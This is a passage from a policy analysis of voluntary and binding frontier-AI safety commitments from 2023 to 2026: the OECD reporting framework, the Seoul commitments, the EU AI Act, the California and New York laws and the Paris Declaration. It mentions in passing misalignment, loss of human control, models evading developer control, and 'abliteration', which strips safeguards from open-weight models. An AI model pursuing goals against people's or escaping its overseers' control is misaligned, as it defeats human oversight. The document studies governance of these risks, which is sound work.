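| 5. Content authentication and provenance | Labels, watermarks, telling users about AI | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment | Safety research, work on social risks | 1, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Digital literacy, health, climate | 9 |

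All eleven actions appear in the reporting framework, but it links them to whole sections rather than individual questions. An answer in section 2 might concern any of six actions, so a reader cannot score each action directly from a report.

### What the OECD checks

The terms are in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report goes through these steps:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that, to the best of its knowledge, the answers are accurate.
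2. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its web links work.
3. The OECD publishes the report in full on its AI policy website, oecd.ai, and lists organisations that commit to the code under a special brand, with their names and logos.
4. The organisation files again within 12 months.

The staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", but they may ask for supporting information, which stays private. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

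The only penalty is removal from the list, which the OECD may impose on an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably need an employee, a journalist or a rival to bring it evidence of inaccurate information or inconsistent conduct.

### Who has reported

*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the first 19 published reports to April 2025. The total reached 20 by June and 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian technology company, published the 25th in early 2026.

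Of the first 24 organisations, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The group included telecoms operators, consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. None of the 25 was based in France, Italy or the United Kingdom, though all three governments had helped write the code.

Five of the companies that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had also joined it but had not reported by 1 May 2026. Inflection had not reported either, although it had welcomed the code in 2023.

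The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, by which time 57 organisations had pledged to use it, including Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere. Japan's communications ministry counted 31 organisations with published answers to the new version on 2 October, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The OECD lists at least one later report, from the Korean organisation By My Side Labs, dated 19 November.

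The rise from 25 to 31 organisations is a net change. Nine Japanese organisations answered the first version but only seven had answered the second by October, so at least two of the original respondents had not answered again. The 31 are only a little more than half the number that pledged.

### What the OECD found

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (One of its web pages later put the number at 25, which is the total for the first version.)

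The OECD found that organisations evaluated risk in very different ways. Some assessed risks to society as a whole, while others assessed only the risks of a particular product. Many combined measurements with expert judgement. Larger technology firms focused more on systemic risks and had more advanced methods.

Many organisations said they tested their systems by red-teaming or with other AI tools. They also described secure test environments and gradual releases, in which a company offers a system to a few users before everyone else. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The G7 code does not ask for thresholds, so they more likely come from the companies' own safety policies.

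Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders seldom see. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, contact with governments and universities was common, but contact with civil society was less developed. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

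Several participants said the exercise had been useful internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit is modest but plausible, and it is the clearest evidence in the analysis that the framework itself had any effect.

### What self-description leaves out

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

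The answers lacked detail partly because many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say that they had policies but said little about how they keep personal details out of training data.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one focused on particular models and ten mixed the two. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

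Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was among the shorter reports, at ten pages. Anthropic's answer to the first question, on how an organisation defines and classifies risks, began "Please see". It answered "Yes" to another question about identifying risks, and referred readers to a page on its website for its methods and metrics for evaluating risk.

That page, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, is more informative. The company describes tests for deception and jailbreaks there and names the British and American government institutes among its outside evaluators. But Anthropic can edit the page at any time, and evidently has done so since filing the report in April 2025, because the page uses the American institute's present name, which dates from June 2025. The link is therefore not a reliable record of what Anthropic was telling the public in April.

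Anthropic was not unusual in relying on links. A third of the first 24 reports did so heavily, and large firms with many public documents did so most. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most scrutiny may "paradoxically provide less granular information" because they prefer to point to documents they control. A more charitable explanation is that companies answering several governments' questions would rather keep one page up to date than repeat the same answers. The OECD could address both concerns by storing a dated copy of every linked page.

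Even a detailed and honest report would not show whether the code had changed an organisation's practices, because the questions cover only current practices and not those from before October 2023.

### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, made up of the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. No independent study has scored companies on the G7 code in comparable detail.

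The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where these contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

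The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places.

| White House commitment | Closest action in the G7 code | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 7 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 3 | 64% |
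| Research on risks to society | 8 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 1 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 9 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 6 | 23% |

The top score, for marking audio and images, is misleading because many companies received full credit for having no models that produced either. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment.

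The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, while its results section gives 23%. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, scores zero in the abstract and full marks in the results. Security is the weakest area by either figure.

Some of the worst results directly concern frontier risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every kind of risk on the White House list. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

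The scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could confirm more than a year after most of the companies had signed. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details private. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

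### How far the scores apply to the G7 code

The code closely follows the commitments, so the study covers most of the conduct the code addresses. It contains nothing on governance policies and little on technical standards or training data.

But the code's softer wording makes it easier to satisfy. For example, a company that offers no rewards for finding flaws could score zero on that commitment and still comply with the code. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies do than of whether they comply with the code.

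The 16 companies are also a favourable sample, because all of them had made their promises publicly and by name, which most developers have never done for the code. Only six had also answered the OECD's questionnaire by May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Those six averaged about 72% in the study, and the other ten about 42%. The companies that volunteer to report seem to be largely the stronger performers, so their reports probably make the industry look better than it is.

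The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, five weeks before the OECD opened the framework, so it cannot show whether public reporting improved companies' conduct. Repeating the study with evidence from 2026 would help answer that question.

### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but replaces many of the open questions with lists of possible answers and room for comment. Model developers, application developers and deployers now have questions suited to their roles. The OECD (2026) also added AI agents as a subject and let organisations cite tools from its existing catalogue. Four months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions, and separate guidance for each role.

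Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that the new version of the form asks explicitly about systemic risks and gives indicative thresholds for them, which improves its coverage of frontier risk. But they also point out that an organisation still does not have to say which risks it faces, or which of its safeguards deals with which risk.

The same study suggests that companies would often leave out dangers such as misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with people's. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, a sample that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

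The OECD's main aim for version 2.0 was to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms. There is a good case for this, because many harms depend on how a bank or a hospital uses a model, and the G7 gave deployers only a short list of principles. Smaller firms also need help. A toolkit that the Canadian government published after its 2025 G7 presidency identifies Actions 1, 2 and 10 as especially hard for them, and a form with ready-made answers takes less time to complete than one that requires 39 written answers.

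Wider participation adds little to knowledge of frontier risk. The organizations that pledged to report include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a report from RATP will not help anyone judge whether a new model could assist in making a biological weapon. For frontier safety, it matters more whether Meta and xAI report, and how much the leading developers disclose, than whether the total number of participants is 31 or 57.

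The two aims need not conflict now that each role has its own questions. The OECD could keep the form short for deployers and ask model developers to list the dangers they tested for, the results, and the safeguard they matched to each danger. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, offers a precedent: it requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or omitting it.

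Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalize companies for being honest and discourage others from taking part. More searching questions could also discourage participation, because reporting is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the questions can stop, losing only its place on the OECD's list.

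## How later commitments and laws used the 2023 texts

Under the G7 code and the testing statement, developers were supposed to check models for dangerous capabilities before release, but faced no consequences if they didn't. Between 2024 and 2026, companies, the EU and two US states adopted this idea and made it more specific, in some cases adding fines. Meanwhile, international summits moved away from frontier risk and returned to it only in the autumn of 2026.

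### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. The signatories included nearly all the companies from the Bletchley statement on testing, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. No Chinese company had joined the Bletchley statement.

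The opening paragraph covers red-teaming, security for model weights, rewards for finding flaws and other practices familiar from the White House commitments of 2023. The new part concerns severe risks. Each company promised to:

1. assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
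3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough;
5. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would be intolerable without safeguards. Its tests show that a new model can do this, so it adds filters and user checks, then pays outsiders to try to defeat them. The company has promised to hold the model back if the outsiders keep succeeding. Under the G7 code, the company could add the filters, record that it had reduced the risk and release the model.

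The thresholds and the promise not to release fill two of the gaps in the G7 code. They also closely match the "responsible capability scaling" in the UK's guidance of October 2023. The UK helped run the Seoul summit and published the companies' commitments, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the company sets its own thresholds, measures its model against them and judges how much risk remains. Home governments give input on the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company can also withhold details from the public if they are commercially sensitive enough, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

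Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, tried to set a common standard. In a statement on the summit's second day, they said they intended to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the following summit, in France. They have not agreed on any thresholds since.

### How companies kept or changed their promises

Companies had until the French summit of February 2025 to publish a framework showing how they would meet the commitments. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with such policies. The commitments had 20 signatories, so at least eight had still published nothing that METR counted.

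The best evidence that thresholds affect releases comes from 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards and security because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an agent in July. But both companies had published their first policies in 2023, so they might well have done the same without the Seoul commitments.

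Other companies published late or incomplete material. xAI published a draft framework in time for the French summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. No body was responsible for deciding who was right, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing results.

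Some companies have also loosened the promise to hold back a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what rivals do, although it may be true, as defenders of such changes usually argue, that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. The changes also fit Guzman and Meyer's warning that soft law is easy to abandon for an advantage over rivals.

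### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, borrows most clearly from the 2023 texts. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models and attributes its list to "international approaches". The list begins with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. It then covers the G7 code's seven risks in much the same order, and repeats the code's description of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The EU's negotiators reached political agreement on the Act less than six weeks after the G7 published its code, so both documents were available to them.

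Courts and officials use a recital to interpret the law's articles, but it does not create a duty by itself. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The EU presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This gives the law a measurable test for who is covered, whereas the G7 referred only to "the most advanced AI systems".

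Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission and published it in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must state in advance what level of risk it will accept, defined partly by measurable capabilities, and should normally bring in independent evaluators. It must report its findings to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and must not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable.

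The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI closely resembles the Seoul commitments. Article 56 of the EU AI Act required officials to take account of "international approaches" when organising the code, and many of the companies consulted had signed the Seoul commitments. The commitments therefore probably had some influence on the code, but the same ideas could just as plausibly have come from the companies' own safety policies.

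Signing the EU code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta, because the Act applies to every provider in its scope and the code is only one way to show compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

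### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Such a developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

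The law defines that risk far more precisely than the 2023 texts did, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

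California's law requires companies to publish their frameworks, follow them and not mislead the public about them, but it does not itself prescribe any test or set any threshold. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to be covered. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The G7 code had called for information sharing but set no deadline.

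California's legislature said in its findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported well enough. This is good evidence that California built on voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence that it built on those made at the Seoul summit, because some of the policies the legislature had in mind predated the summit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. Fines reach $1 million for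 a first violation and $3 million after that.

The deleted ban resembled the G7's aim that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the word "unreasonable" is so common in American law that the resemblance is not evidence that New York lawmakers consulted the G7 code.

### The Hiroshima Process Friends Group

While the EU and the states were making rules for developers, Japan sought more governments' support for the Hiroshima texts. It launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. By August 2026, the Japanese government listed 69 countries and the EU as members, according to 春夏冬.

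A government can join the voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process without passing a law, testing a model or persuading its companies to answer the OECD's questionnaire. These low requirements explain how the group could grow to ten times the size of the G7, and why its growth is little evidence of what developers do.

Members met in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026, when they announced an action plan. Companies and other organisations can support the work through a Partners' Community. The community began with 16 organisations in February 2025, according to CAIDP, one of its members. By October 2026 the community had 52. The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the World Bank and several UN bodies.

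Japan's communications minister, Fujii Hisayuki, told his G7 colleagues in October 2026 that Japan sees the group as a way to share G7 values with the rest of the world. The group also gives countries that were absent in 2023 a place to discuss the texts. But 春夏冬 points out that adding more friendly governments does not by itself lead companies to submit reports.

### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

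France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 had a much broader agenda than Bletchley's. Its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered jobs, energy use and access to the technology. The signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025), listing safety fifth among seven qualities.

In the AI Action Summit statement, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but only noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but added nothing on testing models before release, even though companies were due to publish their Seoul frameworks by the time of the summit.

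This shift did not require anyone to renounce the Bletchley Declaration. Natorski finds that international texts on AI routinely pair great opportunities with serious risks, and cites the declaration as an example. A host can therefore shift the emphasis from one to the other and still appear to be continuing its predecessors' work.

China signed the Paris summit statement, as did India, which had helped organise the summit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries, while VOV World, citing the Élysée Palace, reported 61. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

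The US and British governments had nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". Britain, which had convened the Bletchley summit to discuss the dangers of AI, thought the statement had too little substance on them. A government spokesperson told The Guardian that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

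India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, for instance by giving poorer countries better access to computing power. This emphasis on development made it easy to sign, and almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United Kingdom and China. The United States also endorsed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

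Companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. Both are useful, particularly for countries where few people speak English, but neither requires a company to check whether its model helps anyone build a weapon.

In September 2026, under the US presidency, G20 ministers emphasized national sovereignty. The G20 had given the OECD's principles their widest political support in 2019.

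### The G7 returns to frontier risk

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The UN Security Council discussed AI two days later. France held the G7 presidency that year, and on 20 October its minister for AI chaired an online meeting of the G7's digital ministers, where frontier models topped the agenda.

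The ministers discussed cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could end in loss of control. They also discussed misuse in cyber attacks or in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. These risks are much closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley than to the disinformation and copyright problems that G7 governments had named in 2023.

On testing, the chair's statement refers to measures developers "could" take at every stage of a model's life, expressly including before release. The ministers also wanted a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents. They preferred to use existing bodies and tools, and listed the international network of institutes, standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

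The main new idea was a dedicated high-level group, which the ministers presented only as an option. Four separate G7 groups now deal with parts of the subject, under digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs officials. If a model suddenly made it much easier to attack banks, each group could claim a role and nobody would be in charge. A high-level group could bring them together quickly.

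American officials took part in the meeting, but the text is a chair's statement, like the 2023 statement on testing. It is evidence that the United States was willing to discuss frontier risk with its G7 partners, but hardly of any firmer commitment.

### The Paris Declaration

Three weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on frontier AI with about 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting text. The Élysée published its version as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the text as the Paris Declaration.

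They say their work follows on from the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments and several meetings of 2026, including the September call. They do not list the Bletchley Declaration, though the discussion of loss of control comes from it.

The signatories divided their promises into three parts:

- **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a shared public repository for material such as test protocols and results.
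- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose capabilities, limits and known risks. They will also build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** Governments and companies will share information on serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

A standard format would let readers compare company reports, which they could hardly do with the first ones under the G7 code. The reference to training and internal use is also an improvement, because a model can do damage inside a company's own systems before any customer has access to it. The signatories also recognised the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

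The Paris text is weaker than Seoul's on whether to release a dangerous model, because it contains no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models could therefore continue as before. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The article also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

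The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This promise adds little to the law in countries that have such standards, and it requires nothing of companies where no standards exist.

### Who signed in Paris

Published lists of the signatories differ.

| Source | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian list, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI |
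| Dutch list, 10 November | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, without Sakana AI |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the text as open to new endorsements and still "being updated". It also names four supporters from research and civil society, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) came out the next morning, so the three additional governments it lists probably signed late. Late signing does not explain why the Dutch version omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian version lists.

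Japan is the most doubtful case. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed. She did support the aim. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she joined online, warned of cyber attacks and loss of control, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Japan most likely did sign, because a signatory government's own list is better evidence than a news report that may have relied on the earlier list.

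Neither the United States nor China is on any list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, and Amazon and xAI are not listed, although all four had signed in Seoul.

Even the longer list of Paris signatories includes only four of the ten countries in the 2023 testing statement: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy and the EU are not on it. In late 2026, governments said more about frontier risk than at any time since Seoul, but fewer were willing to sign a statement on it.

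The United States was still willing to sign other declarations on AI. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported a week later that it had joined nine other countries, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, in an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The United States was evidently willing to join international efforts to protect its technology from others, but not to accept common rules for evaluating it.

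### Whether soft law prepares binding rules or delays them

The later texts use those of 2023 in very different ways.

| Text | Who has to act | Consequence of a breach | Link to the 2023 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, by their own promise | Criticism | Practices match the White House commitments; thresholds match UK guidance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the largest models sold in the EU | Fines, restriction or recall | The Act's preamble repeats Bletchley and G7 wording |
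| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Legislators cited companies' voluntary frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Indirect, through California's law |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Signatories, by their own promise | Criticism | Names the Hiroshima Process, but does not adopt the G7 code's list of risks |

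People who think soft law prepares the way for binding rules can cite the EU and California. In the EU, phrases from non-binding agreements between governments entered the preamble of a statute within months. California passed SB 53 in 2025, when the largest developers were already publishing the kind of framework it would require. They therefore had to change little to comply, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. The legislature would have had a harder time if it had needed to invent the idea of a capability threshold.

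The opposite view is that voluntary promises let governments and companies put off stricter rules. CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima Process but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wanted them to turn the principles into enforceable law, with a duty to terminate any system that escapes human control. The developers who signed in Paris promised to have a way to shut down their models but accepted no duty to use it in any particular case.

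Companies have tried to substitute voluntary arrangements for law. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Canada and the UK, two of the governments most involved in the 2023 texts, have not followed them with statutes on frontier models. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the UK's institute still depends on companies' consent.

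It is hard to show that soft law caused either these delays or the laws that did pass. Canada's bill died because Parliament's session ended, and the UK had its own reasons to avoid offending Washington and the companies. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any government had written a text on frontier models. The 2023 texts influenced what the EU's law covers, but probably had little to do with whether the EU passed it.

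In California, voluntary practice may also have limited how strict the law could be. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 passed a year later without either provision, and mainly requires companies to publish and follow their safety policies.

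The weakness of this approach is that a company can lower its own standard. Under SB 53, a large developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can fine a developer for violating its current framework, but not for weakening it.
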